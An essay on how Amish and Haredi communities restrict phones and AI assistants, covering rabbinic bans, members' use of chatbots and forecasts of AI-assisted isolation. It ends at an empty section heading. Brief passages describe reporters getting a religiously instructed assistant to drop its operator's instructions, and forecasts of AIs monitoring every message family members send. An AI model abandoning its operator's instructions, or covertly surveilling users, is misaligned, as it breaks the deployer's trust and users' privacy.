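Each Amish congregation has an *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, work and technology. The ministers go over it with the baptised members twice a year, before communion, and may put communion off if members cannot agree. They often wait to see how a device affects people before they rule on it.

Lindsay Ems, a media scholar, spent three years studying Amish settlements in Indiana, starting in 2012, and interviewed about 30 influential members. Her book *Virtually Amish* is based on this research. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes one settlement's quarrel over mobile phones. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls. Many members had bought cell phones, but several ministers wanted them to give the phones up. The ministers worried that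 private text messages could help people start affairs and that smartphones would tempt them to look at pornography.

The settlement responded with the "black-box phone", an ordinary landline handset attached to a box that connects to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A crew shares one phone. It cannot send texts, anyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it is too bulky to carry around. The ministers had concluded that they could accept calls as long as they weren't private, but an assistant on a personal phone makes private conversation possible again.

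Other compromises have been less stable. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, sells a "plain computer" for word processing, spreadsheets and accounts, with no internet connection, music or games. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), that he sells about 400 a year and never asked his church for permission. Some communities banned the machine. More often, he says, they took it up, wanted more programs than he would allow, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". (Those communities also stopped buying from him, so he is not a neutral witness.)

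Hoover defends the computer by arguing that it lets members keep their own small businesses instead of working all day in big factories, where he fears outsiders would influence them too much. Banning a useful tool can thus increase contact with the outside world. But he may worry too much about factories, since in the Geauga County records, factory workers' children were no more likely to leave than farmers' children.

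Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their church forbade it. One of her closest contacts, a 57-year-old minister she calls Noah, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She regards such cases as exceptions that members work out in conversation with relatives and leaders, not as hypocrisy. The leaders, she says, would rather teach "proper use" than write every exception into the Ordnung.

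That may be right, but people would also behave this way if they no longer felt bound by the rule. The test is whether they would give up the phone if their ministers insisted, and Ems's interviews with leaders and business owners cannot show that. Those interviewees also have good reason to describe their exceptions as principled. Hoover calls them "loopholes" and expects a "big split" over smartphones among the Lancaster Amish. *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review in Anabaptist World, places Ems among the optimists and contrasts her with a researcher named Jantzi, who expected Facebook and its imitators to undermine values central to Amish culture.

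If the split comes, both sides will probably still drive buggies and count as Amish, so membership figures would not change even though one side had given up a norm that the other kept.

### How Haredim came to carry filtered phones

In May 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader says the leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon realised they could not have one (Keene, *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the Forward). They settled for filters, and a small industry grew up to supply "kosher" devices that either filter the internet or have no browser.

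In Israel, a committee of rabbis can also block telephone numbers, according to Israel National News. Kosher lines there have recognisable numbers, so a school or matchmaker can often tell what kind of phone a family uses. The phone therefore marks membership, much like a black hat, and people have a reason to carry a kosher phone whatever they privately think of the internet.

Avoiding smartphones has some serious drawbacks. JNS reported in *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts* that hundreds of thousands of Haredim with basic phones did not receive early warnings of incoming Iranian missiles. In June 2022, speakers at two huge rallies for Hasidic women told them to give up smartphones and delete their social media profiles. Critics objected that women would lose income and access to information.

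Women play an important part in enforcing such rules at home. Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, an Israeli communication scholar, collected questionnaires from 82 women, about half of them Amish and half Haredi, for a 2017 paper in *New Media & Society*. Both groups described the dangers of the internet in similar terms but differed in how much they used it. Many Haredi women support their families while their husbands study, which makes the internet harder to avoid. Neriya-Ben Shahar argues that the women act as both gatekeepers and agents of change, and that they gain respect by following the rules strictly.

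This may not carry over well to assistants, because a woman earns respect for refusing a smartphone when her neighbours can see that she has none, and they cannot see what she asks an assistant at work. The sample was also small, and women who gain respect by disapproving of the internet may disapprove of it more strongly on a questionnaire than they do in practice.

### Doubters who stay

Fader's book *Hidden Heretics* (2020) describes ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who had secretly stopped believing. They kept the dress and public observances and still sent their children to ultra-Orthodox schools, mainly because they did not want to lose or hurt their families. They found one another on blogs, and later in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Men generally found this double life easier than women did because they had more time and freedom of movement. Rabbis came to blame the internet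 for a crisis of faith.

These people still looked observant in public, but in private they had stopped deferring to the rabbis. Her book does not show how many such people there are, because they were hiding and she could study only those who would talk to her.

Fader's doubters wanted company as well as information. Other doubters could reassure them that they were not mad, but could also expose them. An assistant is safer for them to confide in because it can't gossip to the neighbours, but it can't be a friend who attends the same weddings and knows about their doubts. If Berger was right that beliefs depend on the people around us, an assistant may do more to help someone begin doubting than to help them settle into disbelief.

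### The bans on AI

In spring 2023, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidim, based in New Square, New York, issued what seems to have been the first Hasidic ban on AI. They called the technology "open to all abominations, heresy, and infidelity without limits" and prohibited it in any form, "even by phone", according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*.

Others soon followed. Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that most Hasidic communities around New York banned AI outright that spring and considered it far worse than the unfiltered internet. The leader of the Bobov Hasidim called it "the entranceway to the abyss". The two rival leaders of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, told their followers to avoid AI. Two filter companies, Meshimer and Geder, blocked all AI-powered websites until they could find a way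 to filter them.

By late 2025 people could call or text AI services from phones with no internet connection, so a kosher phone no longer kept AI out. America has no committee like Israel's to block the numbers. On 4 January 2026 Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, brought together leaders of more than a dozen yeshivas and four Hasidic dynasties in Lakewood, New Jersey. They agreed to hold a day of fasting and prayer, when schools would warn pupils against AI, and to promote phones that block it. Members who could not fast all day were to fast for half of it, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. When Keene wrote about the meeting, nobody had announced a date, and he doubted that the fast would happen.

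Besides heresy, the rabbis feared addiction to chatbots and false relationships with them, especially among children and teenagers. One rabbi who attended told Keene that people who get used to hearing what they want from a chatbot will not cope with friction in a marriage. The leaders also objected to AI in religious study. Haredi men are supposed to toil over the Torah, and one leader complained that AI can supply a talk for the Sabbath table "at the push of a button". He wanted men to open the book, find a question and work out an answer.

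This objection would apply equally to an assistant that gave impeccably Haredi answers, because it doesn't depend on whose values the assistant applies. Some Amish reasoning is similar. *You hold the whole world in your hand* explains that the Amish accept human limits as a form of humility, and that limits on technology help teach that humility. In both cases, a tool that saves effort can damage a practice whose purpose is the effort itself, even if the tool's answers are unobjectionable.

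Phone suppliers responded quickly, and by 20 February several models sold to Orthodox families blocked AI chatbots, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Orthodox educators. The newsletter also responds to people who say they use AI at the office and can't see the problem. It argues that an adult with a computer has other sources of information and uses AI for particular tasks, while a child with only a basic phone may use the chatbot for everything, from checking the weather to settling arguments, until it becomes the child's "window to the world".

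The newsletter gives no data for this, but the argument fits the transmission model and lowers the retention it predicts for the strictest homes. In the earlier illustration, an assistant that supplied a quarter of outside influence lowered retention from 98 to about 90 percent. If strict rules have removed other sources, the assistant's share might be half, and retention would fall to 81 percent if parents did not respond. A community that keeps out newspapers, television and the web but fails to block one phone number that reaches an assistant may be more exposed to assistants than a less careful community.

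In a letter of 21 February, the leaders of the Ger Hasidim called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and absolutely forbade any interaction with it, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Spiriton's fuller report describes a narrower rule. Ger Hasidim may not converse with an AI model, even to earn a living, but they may use filtered tools that produce technical output without free conversation, under the guidance of a special oversight centre. The rabbis apparently saw conversation as the main danger.

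This only partly fits the club model's prediction about bans and well-paid work. The leaders of Ger allowed some exceptions for work, but refused one for the kind of AI that many office workers now use most.

Aaron Teitelbaum, one of the two Satmar leaders, went further in late May 2026 with an emergency address broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. He said that boys, girls and married yeshiva students were already among the "many victims", and that anyone could reach AI from a kosher phone in a moment. In the earlier struggles, he said, families could keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, but "this time there is no such solution," according to Israel National News. He said that anyone who knew of a person with a connection to AI had to report them to the institution's administration or share in the sin.

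In 2023 Teitelbaum had strongly ordered his followers to avoid AI, so the broadcast suggests that many had not obeyed, or at least that he thought so. But repeated bans do not necessarily mean that authority is failing. The Skver rabbis had mentioned phones in 2023, but access to AI by phone became much easier afterwards, and even a perfectly obedient community would need a new warning about a new means of access. A preacher also has reasons to exaggerate a danger.

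The duty to report is a greater change than the ban. Leaders can see what members wear but not their conversations, so the duty relies on members to watch each other. That might deter casual users. But for someone with serious doubts, it makes a brother or a classmate riskier to confide in, while an assistant on a hidden phone remains as private as before.

### Ridicule and dissent

Many people laughed at the Lakewood meeting, including some Haredim. One Instagram joke called the result the first "AI-generated fast". Byron (2026) reports in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness does not matter if nobody follows his rules. Frieda Vizel, who gives tours of Hasidic New York, had recently seen an advertisement for an AI seminar in a Hasidic newspaper.

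The jokes are weak evidence that rabbis are losing authority. Haredim have no central governing body, so a man who laughs at another group's leaders may still do everything his own rabbi tells him. Mockery from followers of the rabbis who attended would be better evidence, but the reports do not identify who made the jokes.

Rabbis outside the strictest groups disagreed more politely. In a January 2026 interview published by the Rabbinical Alliance, Gil Student of the Orthodox Union, which serves mostly less strict Orthodox Jews, said that banning technology had worked for some communities but would not work for his. He thinks children will eventually need AI at work, and that teaching them to use it probably falls under a parent's religious duty to teach a child to earn a living. He also said that people already ask ChatGPT about Jewish law, and that "it is not right to abandon people" to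 it. Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost every day but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law, according to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026).

The only figures on such questions come from an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. Among her ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States, 94 percent used AI at least once a week and two thirds asked it about Jewish law, according to a summary of a Times of Israel article on the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru. These figures are almost certainly far too high for Haredim in general, since only about half of American adults use chatbots at all, and an informal survey about technology attracts people who use it. The survey does suggest that Haredim who use assistants commonly ask them about Jewish law.

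The same article describes the Technology Awareness Group, which filters devices for Orthodox Jews. Its founder, Nechemia Gottlieb, admitted that the group cannot yet control AI effectively. One of its technicians in Brooklyn, who has been making phones kosher for ten years, had a customer who wanted the AI assistant removed from WhatsApp. This suggests that some Haredim want stricter devices than they already have, but nobody had asked the technician for this before, so few had probably noticed that they could reach an assistant through WhatsApp.

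### Shomrim's test in Bnei Brak

Shomrim's reporters, posing as yeshiva students on the filtered computer in Bnei Brak, received practical advice as well as reassurance and arguments. When they posed as the student attracted to men, the assistant told them how to contact support groups and encouraged them to think more independently and rely less on the community. When they raised the possible end of the Haredi exemption from military service, it encouraged them to enlist and told them whom to contact. In a conversation about God, it described several theologies, including some that rule out a supreme being.

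A real student would probably have the most trouble with the contact details. Unlike an opinion in favour of enlistment, a telephone number gives him something he can act on that afternoon. The reporters chose only sensitive subjects and did not ask how a student might make peace with his rabbi or find more joy in his studies.

Malki, the young woman who left her Hasidic community, was a real user. She told Spiriton she grew up believing that the outside world had no normal people and that monsters ran the organisations that help people leave. She did not dare to contact one of these organisations until a year after she left. In the meantime, she asked an assistant about jobs, how to start a life outside, and how to tell her parents she was going.

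Her doubts came first, so her case supports the exit-cost theory better than any theory in which an assistant talks a believer out of her faith. The assistant gave her the practical help that the organisations offer, without her having to approach people she feared. It may also have reduced her fear by describing the outside world as a place where ordinary people live. That would have changed her beliefs as well as made leaving easier, since her community had taught her that outsiders are dangerous.

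Binyamin Chuta, the Haredi arbiter of Jewish law who opposes AI, is more concerned about people who have no thought of leaving. He fears that an assistant will become "a rabbi that gives permission for everything", even if it never makes a factual mistake. The first of two claims in this fear is that assistants present many opinions where a rabbi would give one ruling. Tsuria and Tsuria (2024) found that earlier chatbots emphasised the diversity of opinion when asked about Judaism, Islam and Christianity. But the assistant in Bnei Brak presented the law on enlistment as perfectly clear.

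Chuta's second claim is that people given several opinions will choose the easiest. No study has tested this among Haredi users, but an answer printed in J. The Jewish News of Northern California shows the kind of easy option they might be offered. It explained that a forbidden act might become permissible if the user did it indirectly or in an unusual way, such as pressing a button with a knuckle instead of a finger. Jewish law recognizes both categories, so a user who took the advice could feel fully observant.

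Rabbis also give lenient rulings. *AI Paskening Halacha*, on a website for Chabad Hasidim, explains that a ruling depends on the circumstances and on the questioner's level of observance, and that a rabbi may give two people opposite answers to the same question. A rabbi who knows the family can judge whether a hardship is real. An assistant has only the user's description, which he can exaggerate. Even if assistants and rabbis were equally lenient on average, members could decide for themselves who deserves leniency, and Chuta would lose authority even if no one became less observant.

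He also tells of a man at his yeshiva who had not spoken to his wife for four months. The man said she had heart-to-heart conversations with an AI and no longer needed him. The story comes second-hand from an opponent of AI and is based on the husband's version. The wife may have turned to the AI because her husband was not speaking to her.

If David's friends removed their strict filters to make their AI tools work, they also lost any protection those filters gave against other online content. Trying to control one technology would then have weakened control over the internet as a whole. But he knows only a few such people, and they may have installed milder filters since. The filter companies could check how common this is, since they know how many customers cancel and could ask them why.

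His account also suggests how rules change. A leading rabbi in his community, one of the most opposed to technology, told a meeting that banning the internet was impossible. The rabbis then argued about how much access to allow. They seem to have kept some authority by giving up a norm they could no longer enforce.

### ChatGPT in Holmes County

The Wengerds belong to an Old Order Amish congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, and own or work for several businesses. Daniel Wengerd is a minister. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), in New York Magazine, reports that his congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and internet access through a religious filter. German writes that each of the roughly 2,600 Amish churches in the United States decides such matters for itself.

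Several of the Wengerds use ChatGPT, mostly for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John, who is 19, sees an advantage in having no assistant at home: "So the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips." Both remarks appear in Dupré's article for the website Futurism, *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, which summarises German's article. John can use an assistant at work but not at home, which supports Ems's view that the setting of a technology matters to the Amish as much as the technology does.

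The separation between work and home is not complete, however. Daniel had ChatGPT help him write his wife a Valentine's note. Mary Ellen could tell at once that it was too eloquent for him, and the family still teases him about it. John's brother Lewis needed to research an excavating machine for his employer but had no computer at hand, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* quotes both stories.

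Nobody in these stories appears to have left the church, broken one of its rules or defied a minister, and one of the users is a minister. But the smartphone ban is less effective than it was. When the congregation allowed flip phones, members could use them to reach only other people. Now they can also call an AI assistant, which Lewis could have asked about his marriage prospects as easily as about excavators. The congregation might restrict such calls or decide that they do no harm, and its authority could survive either decision.

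The article also exaggerates how many Amish use AI. The magazine's introduction, reproduced on the reading site ponder, describes some sects as "all-in on ChatGPT". Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. According to the website Amish America, Yoder's estimates may miss young people, some of whom have smartphones. An Amish woman who commented there had never heard of the telephone number.

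All the users mentioned above are relatives, and German calls them "one clan of early adopters". They are also men with businesses or jobs, talking to a visiting journalist about a tool they like. If any of them had asked an assistant whether to stay Amish, they would have had little reason to say so in front of their family.

Lewis Wengerd's call amused his family, while similar calls led the Lakewood rabbis to plan a fast. These reactions may reflect real differences between the two communities. Holmes County Amish men leave school at about 14 and go to work, where an assistant can help with tasks such as writing invoices. A yeshiva student has no such tasks, and a tool that saves him the effort of study threatens the main thing his community asks of him. The Lakewood rabbis also lead tens of thousands of people and worry about the most vulnerable among them, whereas Daniel Wengerd can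 ask the members of a few dozen households how they use their phones.

But the contrast also depends on whom the journalists interviewed. German spent his time with contented members who had work to do, while Spiriton's main sources were a woman who had left, a rabbi who opposes AI and a man describing his rabbis' retreat. An Amish teenager wondering whether to be baptised might have told German something closer to Malki's story. Some Haredi users are also much like the Wengerds. Two of Chuta's daughters work in graphic design and accounting, and he says his daughters use AI tools regularly.

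## Forecasts of stronger isolation and assistants built by communities

Most of the Haredi and Amish leaders who have dealt with AI were trying to limit a tool that outsiders had built. Some forecasters expect communities to use AI to isolate themselves more easily and thoroughly than before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, imagines Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

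### Shlegeris's argument

Shlegeris assumes a future in which several things have gone well. AI systems have not seized power, and no small group has used them to dominate everyone else. People share the wealth that AI produces, perhaps through an income funded by taxes on AI companies. Laws on isolation stay roughly as they are in America, where parents may homeschool their children, and no government requires every assistant to show its users other points of view.

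These conditions are hard to meet. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that people could probably make advanced AI reliably do what they intend, given enough time and effort, but it does not predict that they will. The condition about wealth may be just as hard to meet. States and markets have provided for ordinary people partly because they relied on their work, and may stop once machines can do it.

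If the conditions hold, Shlegeris expects the outside world to become more threatening. AI could invent and test new entertainments and social movements much faster than people can, which would speed up cultural change. Manipulation would also get cheaper. Today a skilled swindler can profit from studying a billionaire but not a schoolteacher. If AI labour costs almost nothing, everyone is worth targeting, and a stranger who flirts with you may be following a plan that took an AI the equivalent of years to prepare. Parents who wanted to protect their children from these influences would be right about the danger.

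AI would also make it easier for parents to shield their children from outside influences. Homeschooling parents now have to check every book and website, and they often settle for novels and textbooks that are worse than secular ones, because a small community has few talented writers. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that reflect the community's values and teach university-level calculus without mentioning evolution. It could also read every message a child sends.

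Isolation also hurts people economically, since children from insular communities often lack the qualifications and contacts that good jobs require. Shlegeris points out that this would hardly matter if nobody had to work. And if medicine ended ageing, the elders who set a church's rules would never have to hand the church over to a younger generation.

The argument also depends on people wanting this. Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how his congregation will fare. The AI tells him that the members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. Shlegeris thinks many people would accept such help, because most would choose a belief central to who they are over a general principle of following the evidence. He is not confident that this will happen, but thinks the possibility deserves attention.

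The end of ageing is the most speculative step, and it would do less to preserve a community than it seems. If one member in a thousand left for good each year, only 37 percent of the original members would remain after a thousand years. If one in a hundred left each year, about one in 23,000 would remain. Unless isolation were almost perfect, even a community of people who never aged would need to raise children and keep them in the community, as the Amish do now.

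### Whether people would change their minds

Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic. They expect that believers with enough time and good information would revise their beliefs, and that young-earth creationists, for example, would eventually accept the geological evidence. Shlegeris answers that these people prize truth-seeking and wrongly assume that everyone else does too. A devout Christian whose assistant concludes that Christianity is unfounded can switch to one that disagrees.

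Believers may also gain standing by refusing to reconsider their beliefs. A man who never misses a service and avoids sceptics impresses his congregation, and one who has his AI screen out every challenge to his faith might impress it too. Carrying a kosher phone, which restricts what its owner can access, already signals commitment in a somewhat similar way.

The optimists' prediction also depends on what counts as reflection. A geologist might recommend reading both sides and weighing the evidence, while a Hasid might recommend twenty years in a yeshiva. Nobody knows whether these procedures would lead to the same conclusions. People have come to agree on some moral questions, such as slavery, which is a reason to expect more agreement. But believers who distrust the geologist's procedure have no reason to try it.

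Another reply to Shlegeris is that isolation would be incomplete, because most people would eventually talk to an honest AI from outside, by accident or out of curiosity, however loyal their own assistants were. If that AI cared about them and explained things well, it could persuade them to stay in touch until they had talked everything through. Shlegeris responds that a community would have trouble telling an honest outside AI from one that would rob its members. Parents would therefore have good reason to let their own AI monitor any conversation with an unfamiliar one.

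His response is more convincing for children than for adults. Parents can legally control most of what a ten-year-old reads, but a sealed community would need some way to stop adults from buying a second phone, and the law might not allow it. Developers could also refuse to let anyone use their models to isolate a community, though their written policies leave room for argument about which topics a church school may tell its assistant not to discuss.

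*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, describes a contest between AIs that rationalise bad beliefs and AIs that supply good ones. If both are equally capable, the outcome will depend mainly on which ones people choose to consult. A separate essay from Forethought predicts that values will shift dramatically over long periods. Isolation would not prevent all such shifts, because some start inside a community, as when the Jehovah's Witnesses' own leaders relaxed the rules on blood.

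### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist, also expects strict communities to outlast the mainstream, but in his forecast they succeed because technology stalls. *The Insular Fertile Future* begins with falling birth rates. Hanson calculates that if the population halved every two generations, seven billion people would take about 1,600 years to die out. Long before then, groups that have many children and keep them as members would make up a large share of humanity. When he wrote the piece, Hanson was unsure that any existing group could keep growing, because so many of their young people leave. In later posts he is more confident, noting that the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling about every 20 years.

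*Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* adds that a shrinking population would mean a shrinking economy. Hanson expects innovation to stop for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. Groups that resist new technology usually fall behind, but they would lose little if there were no new technology to resist. Shlegeris also expects that groups will lose little by separating, but for the opposite reason, that everyone will be rich whether or not they join in.

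Hanson's projection holds only if current trends last a very long time. There are about 2.7 million Amish and Haredim today. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would number about 87 million in a century, roughly one percent of today's world population, and would reach eight billion after about 230 years.

An assistant that weakened retention would delay the growth Hanson forecasts more than prevent it. In the earlier illustration of the transmission model, with six children per couple, a community with 98 percent retention would take about 215 years to grow from 2.7 million to eight billion. With 64 percent retention, the model's rate if an assistant replaced every other outside influence, it would take about 355 years. But if families also shrank from six children to three, the community would shrink by about 4 percent each generation. AI would therefore threaten Hanson's forecast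 most by changing how many children people want, as soap operas seem to have done in Brazil.

Hanson compares the growth of these groups to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire. The comparison is loose, because early Christianity won many converts and the Amish win hardly any. The mainstream could also survive by recruiting the children of strict communities, even if its own members had few children. Hanson himself mentions that the majority might try to suppress insular groups as they grew. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he writes that their success depends on continued tolerance and that only a tiny fraction of cults ever become both fertile and durable.

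Hanson treats AI in his argument mainly as a possible new population. He believes that large modern cultures suffer from "cultural drift", in which norms change quickly and there is too little competition to weed out harmful changes. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* considers what would happen if AIs, or computer simulations of human brains, could fully replace human workers. Companies could copy such minds faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall to subsistence level and cultures with harmful norms would fail quickly. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is somewhat optimistic about this prospect if people neither protect AIs from competition nor force them to keep human values.

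If that happened, Hanson expects that the cultures of digital minds, not the Amish and Haredim, would dominate the world. He regards this as the most likely way to avoid the decline he predicts, but in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he still thinks that human-level AI probably won't arrive within the roughly 70 years of innovation he believes are left. That is the weakest step in his forecast, given how fast AI is improving. He doesn't consider in any of his posts whether a young Amish man's conversations with an assistant would affect his decision to be baptised.

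### How a community builds an assistant

Communities can already try a small part of what Shlegeris describes. The cheapest way to make an assistant follow a tradition is to give a general-purpose model written instructions. But the model keeps everything it learned in training, so a user may be able to get it to stop following those instructions, as happened in Bnei Brak.

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot from the technology company Longbeard, goes further by giving its model church documents to work from. *Catholic chat bot*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes Matthew Sanders, who runs Longbeard, telling a forum that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine and that the company wondered, "can we do this better than ChatGPT?" At that time the chatbot drew on more than 5,700 documents of official teaching and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. By July 2025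 it had 27,000 documents, and Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 users a month, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025).

In this technique, called *retrieval*, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest. The language model then receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to base its answer on them. Users can check the answer against the sources, which they can't do when the model answers from its training alone. But a general-purpose model was trained on a vast range of secular text, and may draw on it when the passages are unclear or don't settle the question.

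Retrieval also finds the passages most similar to a question, which may not be the authoritative ones. Suppose Jehovah's Witnesses had an assistant that searched their publications, and a member asked it about accepting platelets. Decades of articles would tell her to refuse, and only a few recent ones would leave the choice to her conscience. Unless the builders marked the old articles as out of date, the assistant could easily repeat a rule that the leaders had dropped.

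Longbeard is now training models from scratch to keep them in line with Catholic theology, because *fine-tuning*, which means giving an existing model further training, has not worked for the company. The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, an interview with Sanders, covers the reasons. A model trained without the rest of the internet has fewer conflicting views to revert to, but it probably also handles other subjects less well, so its users would have a reason to keep ChatGPT for work.

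Ang (2025) likewise concludes that a Catholic AI needs a deep grasp of Scripture as well as a database of documents. He is not a fully independent critic, because he presented an early version of the article at an event about Magisterium AI and thanks Sanders for his comments.

For many strict communities, the larger obstacle is that their norms are not written down. Someone would have to record an Amish congregation's Ordnung before an assistant could retrieve it, and ministers might find it harder to make quiet exceptions, as they do now, once the assistant was quoting the rule to everyone. Haredi Jews have an enormous literature, but a rabbi's ruling also depends on what he knows about the family asking.

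A community that rents a general-purpose model also depends on the supplier, which can withdraw the model or replace it with one that answers differently. If the community downloads an open model, it can keep the same version indefinitely, but it must find people who can run and repair it. The interview with Sanders connects open models to the Catholic principle of *subsidiarity*, which holds that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them. A Catholic parish would still rely on Longbeard, and a Hasidic court that hired programmers would have to trust them with its members' most private questions.

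Communities would need to test such assistants before relying on them. The consortium's audits covered only general-purpose models. David Wingate, its academic lead, told Sinai and Synapses that he would like religious leaders, psychologists and ethicists to agree on how a model should behave, so that models passing a test could carry a seal of approval. For a Haredi assistant, rabbis could compare its rulings with their own without knowing which were which, and testers could pose as doubting students and argue with it for an hour. The standard would have to be high, because an assistant that ruled correctly 98 percent of the time would give a family asking two questions a day about 15 wrong rulings a year.

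### One model for many traditions

Many believers will use a general-purpose assistant even if their community builds its own. Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* try to make a single model represent many value systems. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could do this, and a model would treat a very small community very differently depending on which one it used.

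Suppose a thousand people consider whether a healthy 14-year-old should leave school and start work, and only the one Amish person among them says yes. An *Overton* model, named after the range of views that a society finds acceptable, would describe all the reasonable answers, and its developers would have to decide whether the Amish one was reasonable. A *distributional* model would give each answer as often as people do, so it would say yes about one time in a thousand. A *steerable* model would say yes to users who wanted an Amish answer.

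Steering would help strict communities most, since it is the only one of the three methods that reliably gives an Amish parent Amish advice. But a teenager who can ask for an Amish answer can also ask for a secular one, unless his parents or his bishop control the setting. The Overton approach could at least include the community's view, though on Berger's theory, seeing that view listed among others might itself unsettle a believer.

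In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", a goal that would suit small communities worse than any of these approaches. In the example, the average answer is no. He was speaking loosely, and OpenAI's written policy on contested questions is closer to the Overton approach.

His remark appears in Associated Press' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), which reports that technology executives increasingly seek advice from philosophers and faith leaders. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. Olah said that moral questions about AI "are not questions a lab can answer" and told his hosts that traditions like theirs had carried such questions for millennia. The speech does not show what advice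 Anthropic has taken. Wingate said that the consortium had given Anthropic feedback on its constitution, but he had no idea whether anything would come of it.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, an idea tied to religions based on scripture. Developers who look for moral principles to extract may favour some traditions and distort others, especially those that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. The Amish are Christians with a scripture, but much of what sets them apart is a way of living together that their ministers teach by example.

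Consultation also favours religions with a leader who can represent them. The Pope can speak for the Catholic Church, which every model in the conversion audit already favoured, but no bishop can speak for all the Amish. A large church may also want something different from a small one. DZ Kalman, who hosts the Sinai and Synapses podcast, observes that the encyclical presents itself as a document for all humanity, while the consortium wants AI to represent particular religions better. Strict communities would gain little from an assistant that followed only principles everyone shares, because they need it to respect their differences.

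### What members might stop needing from each other

A community with a good assistant of its own could still lose some of what holds it together. In the club model's terms, AI can supply some of the teaching, advice and company that members now get from one another. The shared income in the future Shlegeris describes could also replace some of the help they give one another in a crisis.

In the earlier example of a group with a dress rule, each of the five committed members received 30 points from the others' efforts and had 15 left after subtracting the burden of their own time and the rule. If an assistant provided more than half of those benefits to everyone, inside the group or out, members would give up more by staying than they gained from it and would do better to leave. This would be true even if the assistant's answers were consistent with all the group's beliefs.

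Shared wealth would also make it easier to leave. Shlegeris is right that young people would lose less by staying if nobody needed a job. But a guaranteed income would support a Haredi man who left without the schooling for an outside job, so his family would be his main reason to stay. Communities that treat leavers harshly, as Jehovah's Witnesses do, might keep more people than communities that rely on poverty or lack of schooling to keep members.

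Beliefs that require sacrifice could also weaken if Henrich is right about how children learn them. Even ten thousand novels about devout heroes would not show a child what her own parents had given up for their faith. Leaders could limit the damage by designing an assistant to do less. Wingate says he would like an AI to answer a question about grief by telling the user to find a real person, and he thinks a religious community is a good place to find one. A simpler policy, which came up in his conversation with Kalman, is for religious leaders to tell people that major life questions are not for AI at all.

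Longbeard's plans go in the other direction. In June 2026 Sanders announced Ephrem AI, a platform due in 2027 that will answer moral and spiritual questions and offer prayers and readings, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). He wants the Church to shape AI because, he argues, whoever does so will shape "the anthropology of the next generation", meaning its idea of what a human being is. He may well be right that Catholics who use AI are better off with a Catholic one, but the people most likely to ask Ephrem about prayer may be those who would otherwise have asked a priest.

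Of the changes Shlegeris forecasts, monitoring would affect strict communities most. The Satmar duty to report depends on members noticing what others do, while an AI that read every message on a family's devices could report doubts that no brother or classmate had heard about. This monitoring would probably make people more careful before it made them more devout. Hidden doubters like those Ayala Fader studied could no longer safely find one another online. Leaders would see fewer departures and stricter observance, but might know less about what their followers believed.

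## Arguments over whether erosion would be a harm

People who agree on all the retention figures can still disagree about whether a fall would be bad, because one may be thinking of a disappearing way of life and another of a girl who no longer has to marry at 18. A decline can also be a loss without anyone being wronged. If a village choir closes because its singers take up other hobbies, something good has ended, but nobody has wronged the last two singers.

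### What members and outsiders would lose

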